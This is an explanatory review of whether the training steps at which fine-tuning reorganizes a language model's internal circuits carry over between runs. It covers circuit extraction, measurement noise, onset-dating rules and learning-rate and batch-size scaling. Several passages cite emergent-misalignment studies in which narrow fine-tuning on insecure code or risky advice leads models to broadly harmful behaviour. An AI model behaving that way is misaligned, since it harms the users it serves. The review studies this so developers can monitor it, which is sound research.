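# Whether thresholds for circuit reorganization in fine-tuning transfer across tasks, models and training settings

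## What a reorganization threshold is and why its transfer is in doubt

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words across an enormous collection of text. Its developers or others then train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that the learning rate in fine-tuning (which scales each adjustment to the network) is often one to three orders of magnitude below the average in pretraining.

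Some studies of fine-tuning have found that a model's internal workings or behaviour stayed much the same until a certain number of training steps or examples, and then changed. Such a threshold would be useful if it also held for other tasks, models and training settings. A developer who knew that a model changes after 50 steps could stop at 40, or watch the model more closely from there on. But it is far from clear that these thresholds do transfer.

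### Steps, epochs and learning rates

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a small group of examples (a batch), computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would lower it. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,400 code examples with a batch size of 128, so one epoch took 43 steps. At a batch size of 32, it would have taken 169.

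A learning rate schedule typically raises the rate from near zero over the first steps of a run (warm-up) and may lower it later (decay). *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a 50-step warm-up and 32 examples per update on all its arithmetic tasks. The multiplication and division runs had 1,600 training examples and two epochs, or 100 steps, so the learning rate was still rising for half the run. Addition and subtraction of numbers up to 200 had 4,000 training examples and four epochs, or 500 steps. Warm-up took up only a tenth of that run, so the same step number marks a different stage of training in the two cases.

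Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to the layers. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and used it to cut the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. LoRA typically needs a learning rate 20 to 100 times that of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. Wang and colleagues' settings fall in this range. For sums within 100, they used 0.0003 with LoRA and 0.000008 with full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 37. The best rate may also depend on the size, or rank, of the added matrices. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* assumes that it shifts whenever the rank changes, whereas Thinking Machines' *LoRA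 Without Regret* argues that a common scaling factor makes it roughly independent of rank. Either way, because the two methods use different learning rates, ten steps of LoRA are not the same amount of training as ten steps of full fine-tuning.

### Circuits, reuse and reorganization

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Researchers represent it as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. The edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another.

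A model that can add small numbers might use two attention heads to fetch the numbers and an MLP layer in the middle of the network to compute the sum, although real arithmetic circuits have many more parts. If fine-tuning on larger numbers raises the model's accuracy, the same heads may still feed the same MLP layer, only with a stronger signal. This is reuse, in which fine-tuning keeps the pretrained circuit and strengthens, weakens or redirects it. Alternatively, one of the heads may now feed a different MLP layer, which has taken over the sum. This is reorganization, a change in which components or connections carry out the task, rather than in their strength. Reorganization can occur even if all the components stay the same, because the connections between them can change.

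Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers extract the circuit before and after fine-tuning and compare the two versions. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one imagined above. Their pretrained model answered 46.9% of addition and subtraction problems correctly when the numbers stayed within 100, and 9.9% when they went up to 500. Full fine-tuning raised these figures to 96.8% and 63.6%. Most nodes remained in the circuit, but edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues call the result a new circuit. They saw the same pattern in three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters.

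Other studies found that fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), training on arithmetic problems greatly improved a model's ability to track which property belongs to which object in a text, but the same circuit did the tracking before and after. Jain and colleagues took small transformers that had learned to count one letter in generated strings and fine-tuned them to count another. When the learning rate was low and the training data offered a shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old ability. Fine-tuning had added what they call a wrapper, a thin local change on top of the original mechanism. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several similar results, including one in which training on human preferences bypassed a pretrained ability and left it intact.

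Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of experiments, saying that earlier studies used tasks the pretrained model already did well or general training data that did not target the task. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The question matters because a reorganization threshold presupposes that reorganization happens, and in many fine-tuning runs the evidence better supports reuse of existing circuits.

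Circuits do reorganize, at least during pretraining, which is much longer than fine-tuning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the circuit that pythia-1b, a small open language model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Early in training, an attention head in layer 15 is mainly responsible for carrying the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Later, a head in layer 13 takes over this role, and the neurons that fed the old head come to feed the new one.

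### Three ways to state a threshold

Onset is the point in training at which a stated measure of change first passes a stated criterion. A threshold is the claim that onset occurs after a particular number of steps or examples, or a particular amount of weight change.

Much of the evidence on thresholds concerns behaviour, and a good deal of it comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, leads to broad harmful behaviour. For each model they tested, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the "safe step", the last saved checkpoint at which a copy trained on insecure code was not significantly worse aligned than a copy trained on secure code. In runs of about 40 steps, the safe step for DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter open model, was step 8 under both random seeds (the seed fixes the chance elements of a run). For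 Qwen3-235B it was step 24 under one seed and step 12 under the other.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, express a threshold as a number of training examples. They trained a model on risky financial advice until it was misaligned, then on safe advice, and found that it recovered within 40 examples, at step 5. That implies eight examples per step, but they report a batch size of 2, so the figures agree only if each update pooled four batches. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths.

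A researcher can also state a threshold as how far the weights have moved from their pretrained values. The sum of the learning rates of all steps so far is a rough stand-in for this distance.

The three forms describe a single run equally well but can predict different onset steps in other runs. Suppose a run with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.0001 shows onset at step 50. By then the model has seen 1,600 examples, and its summed learning rate is 0.005. A paper could report any of these three figures as the threshold. The table gives the step at which onset should occur in three new runs if the threshold is a fixed number of steps, a fixed number of examples or a fixed summed learning rate.

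| New run | Steps count | Examples count | Summed learning rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 64, rate 0.0001 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Batch size 32, rate 0.00005 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Batch size 64, rate 0.00005 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The learning-rate schedule also matters. If the original run had used a linear warmup over its first 50 steps, its summed learning rate would not have reached 0.005 until about step 75. Measuring the original run more carefully could not show which column is right.

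All three forms assume that little happens before onset, and the circuit evidence gives some reason to doubt this. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the number of nodes and edges that changed between checkpoints fell as training went on. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports something similar for models that continued pretraining on new text. Their circuits for recalling facts lost much of their overlap with the original circuits as soon as training began, and the overlap kept falling. But with only one comparison per epoch, a period of little change within the first epoch would not have shown up.

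### Two hypotheses about onset

One hypothesis is that onset marks a property of the model and the task. A network may have to build one mechanism before it can build the next, and how long that takes would depend on what the network already contains and what the task requires. The best support for this comes from pretraining. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023; ICLR 2024), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch and tracked attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations. These heads appeared abruptly, at a consistent point across seeds, and grammatical ability followed. When Chen and colleagues penalized the specialization during training, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, likewise found that shifts in weight statistics mostly happen around the same step for each model size,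 whatever the seed.

Agreement across seeds is weak evidence because those runs share their learning rate, batch size and schedule, so either hypothesis predicts that they will agree. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) offers a better test because it varied the learning rate. It trained small networks that had learned addition on a new operation. Those with a concentrated addition circuit reached 90% test accuracy after 640 epochs. Those whose circuit was spread over many neurons took 1,540, which was no faster than starting from scratch (1,410). The ordering was the same at a third and at three times the learning rate. So the starting circuit does affect how fast a network adapts, but only the ordering carried over between learning rates, which is a much weaker form of transfer than if the number of epochs had carried over.

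The other hypothesis is that onset marks the moment when the chosen settings have moved the weights far enough. Chen and colleagues raised a version of it against their own result. In their supplement, they say that abrupt transitions may be mainly an artefact of poor hyperparameters (settings the experimenter picks, such as the learning rate) and might vanish under the right architecture and optimizer settings. They cite *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) and *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023). *Omnigrok* studies grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, and traces the delay to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic-style datasets where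 it was first observed. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* examines how much training trajectories vary with the random seed.

Chen and colleagues addressed part of this worry by replotting their runs against the size of the weights instead of the step count, and the jumps remained. The jumps therefore don't exist only because step count was on the horizontal axis. But the replotting used the same runs, so it doesn't show where the jump would fall at another learning rate.

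In a toy model, the learning rate helped determine whether fine-tuning changed the computation at all. Jain and colleagues built a transformer directly from a program that counts one letter, so they knew its attention pattern in advance, and then fine-tuned it to count another letter. At a low learning rate, the model kept attending to the old letter. The pattern changed only when the rate was high enough and the training data offered no shortcut from the old count to the new one. Schreiber and Goldstein found a behavioural effect of learning rate in GPT-4o. Cutting the rate to 0.03 times its usual value removed 76.5% of the emergent misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the trained task.

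The two hypotheses are compatible. The model and task might determine how far the weights must move before the circuit reorganizes, while the training settings determine how quickly they move that far. In that case, the distance would stay the same across settings even though the step count changed.

### What transfer would require

A threshold transfers if it predicts onset in a run that nobody used to find it. The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as "step 50". A threshold can also be a formula that calculates the step from the batch size, the learning rate and perhaps facts about the model. A formula can transfer when a fixed number does not. If onset depends only on the summed learning rate, "step 50" is wrong for two of the three new runs in the table, while "when the summed learning rate reaches 0.005" is right for all three.

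The new run may have different settings, a different task or a different model, and transfer across one of these does not imply transfer across the others. Both runs must use the same measure of change and the same criterion, or their thresholds mark different events. Random variation between runs limits how precise any prediction can be. The safe step for Qwen3-235B differed by a factor of two between seeds with the same settings, so a twofold difference between two runs with different settings is very little evidence that the settings caused it.

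A rule also has to allow for runs where onset never happens. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more models showed it under one random seed but not the other, and the other seven showed it under neither. A rule that gave an onset step for every run would be wrong for the runs where misalignment never appeared, even if it were accurate for the rest.

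## Measuring reorganization and dating its onset

Dating a reorganization requires a measure of how far the circuit has changed and a rule for picking the step at which the change began. Both choices considerably affect the estimated onset. Two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model can differ in more than a quarter of their edges, and the estimated onset for the same run can be step 3 or step 10 depending on how many test samples the researcher draws.

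### How to extract a circuit

Wang and colleagues extracted their circuits using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the method because testing a model's connections, or edges, one at a time takes too long. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers often use, has 32,491 edges.

The method starts from pairs of inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that has the same form but a different right answer. For example, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". A metric, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", measures how strongly the model's output favors the clean input's answer. Activation patching tests an edge directly. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, replaces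 the edge's value with its value on the corrupted input, and measures how much the metric changes. This takes a separate run for every edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effect for all edges at once, using one forward pass each on the clean and corrupted inputs and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradient of the loss (here, the negated metric) with respect to each component's input. An edge's score is the difference between what it carries on the corrupted and the clean input, multiplied by the gradient for the component that receives it.

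This goes wrong where the gradient happens to be flat. Suppose an edge carries the value 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss is 1 when the edge carries 0, falls steadily to 0 as the value rises to 2, and stays at 0 from there on. Corrupting the edge raises the loss by 1, so the edge clearly matters. But the gradient at 4 is zero, and so is the EAP score. EAP-IG avoids the problem by averaging the gradient over several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one:

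score of edge u→v = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here z and z′ are the outputs of component u on the clean and the corrupted input, and each g is the gradient at component v for a different blend of the two inputs. Hanna et al. and Wang et al. both used five blends. If the value on the edge changes in proportion to the blend, its five values in the example are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is −0.5 at the first two and zero at the other three, so it averages −0.2. The score is (0 − 4) × −0.2 = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

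The researcher then averages each edge's scores over many input pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values, because edges that push against the right answer are also part of the mechanism. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, while Wang and colleagues kept 5% because their tasks were harder and their model was larger.

The last step is the faithfulness check. The model runs on the clean inputs again, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If the circuit accounts for the model's performance, that performance should hardly drop. Hanna and colleagues calculate faithfulness as (c − b′) / (b − b′), where c is the performance with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's performance on clean inputs and b′ is its performance on corrupted ones. The score is 0 for a circuit with no edges and 1 for the whole model, and they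 looked for at least 0.85.

Wang and colleagues calculate faithfulness by dividing the gap between the circuit's and the model's performance by the model's performance and subtracting the result from 1. This formula leaves out the corrupted baseline, so if a model scored 0.8 on clean inputs and 0.4 on corrupted ones, an empty circuit would get 50%. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues, and their stated minimum of 70% is easier to reach than it looks unless the corrupted baseline is close to zero.

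The choice of corrupted input also determines what a circuit can include. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues corrupted a problem by changing its operation, so that 12 + 7 might become 12 − 7. An edge that carries only the numbers carries almost the same information on both inputs, so it scores near zero. The resulting circuit covers how the model tells plus from minus and the later computation that depends on this distinction. Comparing these circuits before and after fine-tuning could easily miss a change in how the model fetches the numbers.

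### What Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 24 layers, on five kinds of arithmetic. They trained on 80% of each dataset and used the other 20% to extract circuits and test accuracy. The table gives accuracy before training and after rank-32 LoRA.

| Task | Problems | What the corrupted input changes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
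|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 5,000 | The operation | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 2,000 | The operation | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 5,000 | One term | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 2,500 | The numbers | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 5,000 | The constant | 32.0% | 98.6% |

They extracted a circuit from the pretrained model and from ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. Faithfulness stayed above 80% on most tasks throughout. The main exception was addition and subtraction, at 77.5% before fine-tuning.

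The two- to threefold gap between edge changes and node changes appeared on tasks involving addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples. The earliest layers hardly changed on any task. Full fine-tuning gave similar results to LoRA, as did two other parameter-efficient methods, AdaLoRA and IA3. IA3 produced lower change rates, however, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its having fewer trainable parameters.

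The comparison extends to GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B only for addition and subtraction. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, had the highest node and edge change rates. The three models also differ in architecture, so the result doesn't show that size was the cause.

One of their experiments suggests that the changed edges are more than noise. They gave higher-rank LoRA matrices to the five layers with the most changed edges. On addition and subtraction up to 300, this reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers with the same number of trained parameters. The gap was wider on sequences, 92.2% against 81.7%, but only half a point on multiplication and division. However, for sequences they also doubled the learning rate in the layers with the most changed edges, and they do not say whether the random layers got the same rate.

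Wang and colleagues report that the changes between successive checkpoints shrank, which they describe as convergence, and they report no threshold. Because the largest changes came first, any period of little change before reorganization began would have to fall within the first interval between checkpoints. If they spaced the ten checkpoints evenly, that interval was 10 steps for multiplication and division and 50 steps for sequences, so a threshold in the first few steps remains possible.

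### Problems with the change rate

To summarize a run in one number, Wang and colleagues count the edges that changed between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, divide each count by the number of edges in the initial circuit, and average the results. They do the same for nodes.

The average change rate depends on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges and 300 of them change, at an even pace, over a run. With ten intervals between checkpoints, 30 edges change in each, a rate of 3%. With five intervals the rate is 6%, and with a single comparison between start and finish it is 30%. Two papers could therefore study identical runs and report rates that differ by a factor of ten.

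Noise makes this worse because an edge that drops out of the circuit at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though there is no net change. If small differences in the scores flip 100 edges at every comparison, they add 10 percentage points to the rate regardless of the number of checkpoints. In the example, the rate becomes 13% with ten intervals and 16% with five. More frequent checkpoints therefore increase the share of the measured rate that comes from noise.

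Comparisons within one run avoid the first difficulty, because edges and nodes are measured at the same checkpoints. But edges would probably change more than nodes even if the change were random, because a node leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. Keeping 5% of the edges of GPT-2 small, for example, would leave about 1,600 edges among its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, or about 20 per component, counting each edge at both ends. Finding that edges change two or three times as much as nodes is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning rewires connections in particular, unless a random reshuffling of the same size gives a smaller ratio.

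The 5% cut causes a different problem, because it turns changes in edge strength into changes in circuit membership. The circuit always has the same number of edges, so if fine-tuning strengthens 50 edges that ranked just below the cut and they enter the circuit, they push out 50 others, which may contribute exactly what they did before. Counting the changed edges would then show a reorganization when only edge strengths had shifted. Comparing the full lists of edge scores, as well as the circuits, would help separate the two.

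A better measure of the total change compares each checkpoint's circuit directly with the pretrained one. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If a circuit replaces 300 of its 1,000 edges with others, the two versions share 700 edges out of 1,300, and the index is 0.54. The index does not depend on how many checkpoints lie in between, and plotting it against training steps gives a curve that can be searched for an onset.

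### How much circuits differ when nobody has trained the model

An index of 0.54 is hard to interpret unless we know how much two circuits from the same model differ. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this difference on six tasks, from two-digit addition to school science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they extracted a separate circuit from each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. They did this first with attention heads and MLP layers as the units, and separately with individual neurons.

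With heads and layers, components that appeared in at least half of all the circuits for a task made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 3.9% for neurons. Two neuron circuits, each taken from a single prompt, would therefore look almost entirely different even with no training in between, so comparing them before and after fine-tuning would show an almost complete reorganization whatever the training had done. Even with heads and layers, components that appeared in all 1,000 circuits made up only 38.5% of a circuit on average.

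The extraction method mattered even more than the prompt. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which is similar to EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so a before-and-after comparison cannot mix circuits from different methods.

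The overlap between tasks also weakens the evidence for reuse. In the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG found identical circuits for evaluating logical expressions and for working out which person in a story receives an object. Across all models, disabling a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. If unrelated tasks share most of their components, it is unsurprising that a task keeps most of its components after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' finding that nodes mostly stayed in place fits reuse, but it would also fit considerable reorganization at a finer level.

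Li and Subramani compared sets of components, so their figures do not give a noise floor for edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) provide one for EAP-IG and related methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They extracted edge circuits from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three simple language tasks. They repeated the extraction 100 times on prompts resampled from the same dataset, and also tried new prompts of the same kind, reworded prompts and different extraction settings.

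| What differed between extractions | Circuits made of | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, resampled from one dataset | Edges | 0.56 |
| Prompts, from a new dataset of the same kind | Edges | 0.79 |
| Wording of the prompts | Edges | 0.80 |
| Extraction settings (lowest cases) | Edges | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Method, EAP-IG or RelP | Heads and layers | 0.23 |
| Task, with EAP-IG for both | Heads and layers | 0.56 |

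For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that about 28% of the edges differ. In the invented run above, fine-tuning replaced 30% of the edges and gave an index of 0.54, which is hardly distinguishable from no change when the floor is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8, which corresponds to at most about 11% of edges differing.

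Their floor may be too high for some fine-tuning studies. Many of their circuits were tiny, with sizes of 3 to 33 in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so a few borderline edges could change the index a lot. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint also removes part of the variation that resampling creates. But a claim about how the model does addition in general, rather than on one fixed list of problems, has to hold when the prompts change.

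Prompt wording may matter more than the table suggests. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each sentence in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap after rewording, but they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide such a split. At the least, the mix of templates should stay the same across checkpoints.

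So a change smaller than the floor is no evidence of reorganization, and each study has to measure the floor with its own prompts and settings. One way is to extract the pretrained circuit many times from different samples of the held-out prompts and record how much the results overlap. A later checkpoint counts as changed only if its circuit's overlap with the pretrained circuit is lower than nearly all of the recorded overlaps. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts, extracted the circuits again, and found that those of the pretrained and fine-tuned models were much more stable than those of a randomly initialized one. But they used the test to show that their circuits were sound, and did not adjust their change rate for the instability they measured.

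The floor may also change during training. Li and Subramani found that circuits in the open model OLMo-2-1B were less consistent across prompts after the first 32 billion tokens of pretraining. Méloux and colleagues saw little difference in stability between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which is some evidence that fine-tuning may not change the floor much. Still, a researcher should measure the floor at both the start and the end of the run.

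Better circuit extraction can also reduce noise. Wu and colleagues modified EAP-IG to weight each gradient by how much the edge's value changed at that point on the path. When they resampled the prompts, the resulting circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead extracts a circuit under many settings and scores each edge by how often it appears, which separates a stable core from edges that depend on the analyst's choices. A change in the core would be more convincing evidence of reorganization than a change in the other edges, but the method has been tried only on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and short factual prompts.

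### Different edges, same computation

Even a change well above the floor may not be a reorganization. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task of copying a word from earlier in the text. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but the extraction method had picked different routes through the same mechanism. Edges found with rare words worked about as well for common ones and vice versa, and in all models except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

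Researchers can apply the same test across training. They keep only the pretrained circuit's edges intact in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of its performance remains. If nearly all of it remains, the old circuit is still sufficient for the task, and the new edges are alternative routes or additions. If performance collapses with the old edges but not with the new circuit, the case for reorganization is much stronger. Researchers should also test the new edges in the pretrained model, although there is little performance to recover if that model gets only 10% of problems right.

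To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use one rule under one cue and another under a second cue. In six of these models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different components and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. They also warn against the common shortcut of evaluating a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in it. On their copying task, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide almost any difference between circuits.

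Other evidence suggests that circuits can also differ in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices, including the prompts, the metric and the way of corrupting inputs, and found that the resulting circuits were functionally almost uncorrelated. The circuits were not arbitrary, since their instability score was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Its result may differ from that of Bayat Makou and colleagues because it varied a wider range of choices. Since the results conflict, a fine-tuning study has to test whether different edges do the same thing.

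### Four ways to date onset

Several rules can turn a curve of change against training steps into an onset date, and they give very different answers. In an invented example, a control model gives harmful advice in 5% of its answers. The trained model also starts at 5%, and its rate rises by half a percentage point per step, reaching 10% after 10 steps and 25% after 40. The rise is steady from the first step, so no later step stands out.

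The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff, as in the grokking experiment that dated generalization to when test accuracy reached 90%. The rule is easy to repeat, and its result does not systematically depend on sample size. But the onset depends partly on the cutoff chosen. In the invented run, it is step 10 with a 10% cutoff and step 30 with a 20% cutoff. A fixed cutoff also makes runs with different ceilings hard to compare fairly, since a run that levels off at 15% never reaches a 20% cutoff, however sharply it changed.

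Another rule dates onset to the first checkpoint at which the trained model differs significantly from the control. Schreiber and Goldstein's safe step, the last checkpoint without a significant difference, works this way. The result depends heavily on the number of test samples. With 200 answers from each model, the difference in the invented run reaches the usual 5% significance level at about step 10, when the trained model is at roughly 10%. With 2,000 answers from each, 6.5% against 5% is enough, which occurs at step 3. With 20,000, the difference is significant at step 1.

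The model is the same in all three cases, but the onset date changes because a larger sample can detect a smaller difference. If the difference rises steadily, the detection step is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Two studies that report onset at steps 10 and 3 may therefore have observed the same change. A significance test detects a difference of borderline size only about half the time. With 200 answers per model, the chance of detection reaches 80% only at around step 16.

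Testing at many checkpoints can produce a false onset. If fine-tuning had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant difference, and a study that took the first one as the onset would be dating an event that never happened. Requiring two or three significant checkpoints in a row makes this error much rarer but gives a later onset date.

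A researcher can also fit an S-shaped curve and take its midpoint, the step at which the measure is halfway between its starting and final levels. More samples make the midpoint more precise without moving it earlier. This method requires the measure to level off. The invented run never does, so its midpoint is step 20 if training stops at step 40 and step 50 if it stops at step 100. Wang and colleagues' circuit changes are steepest at the start rather than in the middle, so a midpoint would describe how fast the circuit settled rather than when it began to change.

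A change-point test checks whether the curve has a break. It compares a single straight line with two lines that meet at some step, and reports a change point only if the two lines fit clearly better. On the invented run it should correctly find none, which none of the other rules can do. But it responds to any bend, even a smooth one. Two lines will fit a behaviour that doubles every ten steps better than one line will, although that curve has no break either. The test also needs a fair number of checkpoints on each side of the break.

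| Rule | Onset in the invented run | What can move the date when the model is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Step 10 for a cutoff of 10%, step 30 for 20% | The cutoff |
| First significant difference | About step 10 with 200 samples per model, step 3 with 2,000 | Sample size, number of tests |
| Midpoint of a fitted curve | Step 20 if the run has 40 steps, step 50 if it has 100 | Length of the run, shape of the fitted curve |
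| Change-point test | None | Number of checkpoints, curvature |

The choice of measure can create a bend in a learning curve. Suppose a model has to get four digits right to solve a problem, and its chance of getting each digit right rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its accuracy on whole problems goes from 6% to 24% to 66%. The gradual improvement now looks like a late surge, and a change-point test on whole-problem accuracy may well find a threshold that is absent from per-digit accuracy.

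The change-point test and a midpoint are a reasonable pair for assessing a claimed threshold, since the test checks for a break and the midpoint dates the rise without depending on sample size. A fixed cutoff is more useful for a developer who has decided how much of a behaviour is too much. The significance rule suits neither purpose well unless everyone uses the same sample size. These rules also work for circuits, with overlap as the measure and repeated extractions in place of test samples, but a circuit and a behaviour may have different onsets, and the circuit need not change first.

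### Checkpoint spacing and seeds

A researcher who saves a checkpoint every 8 steps cannot know where between two checkpoints the change began. If it began at step 17, reporting the last unchanged checkpoint gives 16, and reporting the first changed one gives 24. Studies that use different rules will disagree by a whole interval even if they saved at the same steps. Reporting both ends of the interval avoids this.

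Evenly spaced checkpoints also date early onsets poorly. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, an onset at step 93 appears as 100, an error of 8%, but an onset at step 3 appears as 10, more than three times the true value. Saving at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on keeps the reported step within a factor of two of the true one. In Wang and colleagues' runs, where the largest changes came first, this schedule would have shown whether there was an initial period of little change.

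Onset varies between seeds, and measurements within one run cannot reveal this variation. Suppose its standard deviation is 6 steps and checkpoints are 10 steps apart, which adds an uncertainty of about 3 steps. The combined error for a single run is then about 6.7 steps. Halving the checkpoint spacing would reduce this only to 6.2, while averaging four seeds would reduce it to about 3.3. Averaging does not remove the delay from always reporting the first changed checkpoint, which is about 5 steps with this spacing.

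When there are several seeds, it is better to date the onset in each run and then compare the dates than to date it from the averaged curve. If each run changes abruptly but at a different step, the average rises gradually, and a change-point test on it may miss the break that every run contains. A run that has not changed by its last step, say step 40, should be recorded as "later than step 40, if at all", because leaving it out would make the average onset too early. Wang and colleagues describe averaging over five seeds for accuracy but not for their circuit changes, so it is unclear how much the circuit results would vary between runs.

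## Separating step count from learning rate, schedule and batch size

Circuit reorganization that starts at step 20 in one run and step 80 in another may start after the same amount of training in both, because a step moves the weights further in some runs than in others. A threshold can transfer between the two runs only if some quantity has the same value when reorganization starts in each. Which quantity that is depends on what moves the weights to the point of reorganization, and each possible cause gives a different prediction.

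### What stays constant at onset

Suppose a circuit reorganizes once the weights have moved a distance D in a particular direction. Let T be the number of steps to onset, η the learning rate (constant for now) and B the batch size. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the weights by η times the batch gradient. The batch gradient is the average gradient over the whole dataset, which has size μ in that direction, plus noise from the random choice of examples. If the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of σ, the noise in the batch gradient has a standard deviation of σ/√B.

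When the average gradient dominates, the weights drift by ημ per step and reach D when T·η = D/μ. D/μ does not depend on the training settings, so T·η at onset is the same in every run on the same model and task. Batch size has no effect because a larger batch estimates the average gradient more precisely but does not change its size. The result also holds approximately when the gradient changes during training, provided the steps are small enough. SGD then follows nearly the same path at any learning rate, and the rate only determines how far each step moves along it.

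When noise dominates, successive steps mostly cancel. T independent steps of size ησ/√B typically add up to ησ√(T/B), so onset comes when T·η²/B reaches a fixed value. A larger batch therefore delays onset, and halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps before it.

After T steps at batch size B, steady drift is proportional to T and random drift to √T, so steady drift is larger once T·B exceeds (σ/μ)², whatever the learning rate. If σ is 20 times μ, random drift is larger for the first 400 examples, or about 12 steps at a batch size of 32 and 3 steps at 128. Random drift is therefore a plausible cause mainly for very early onsets.

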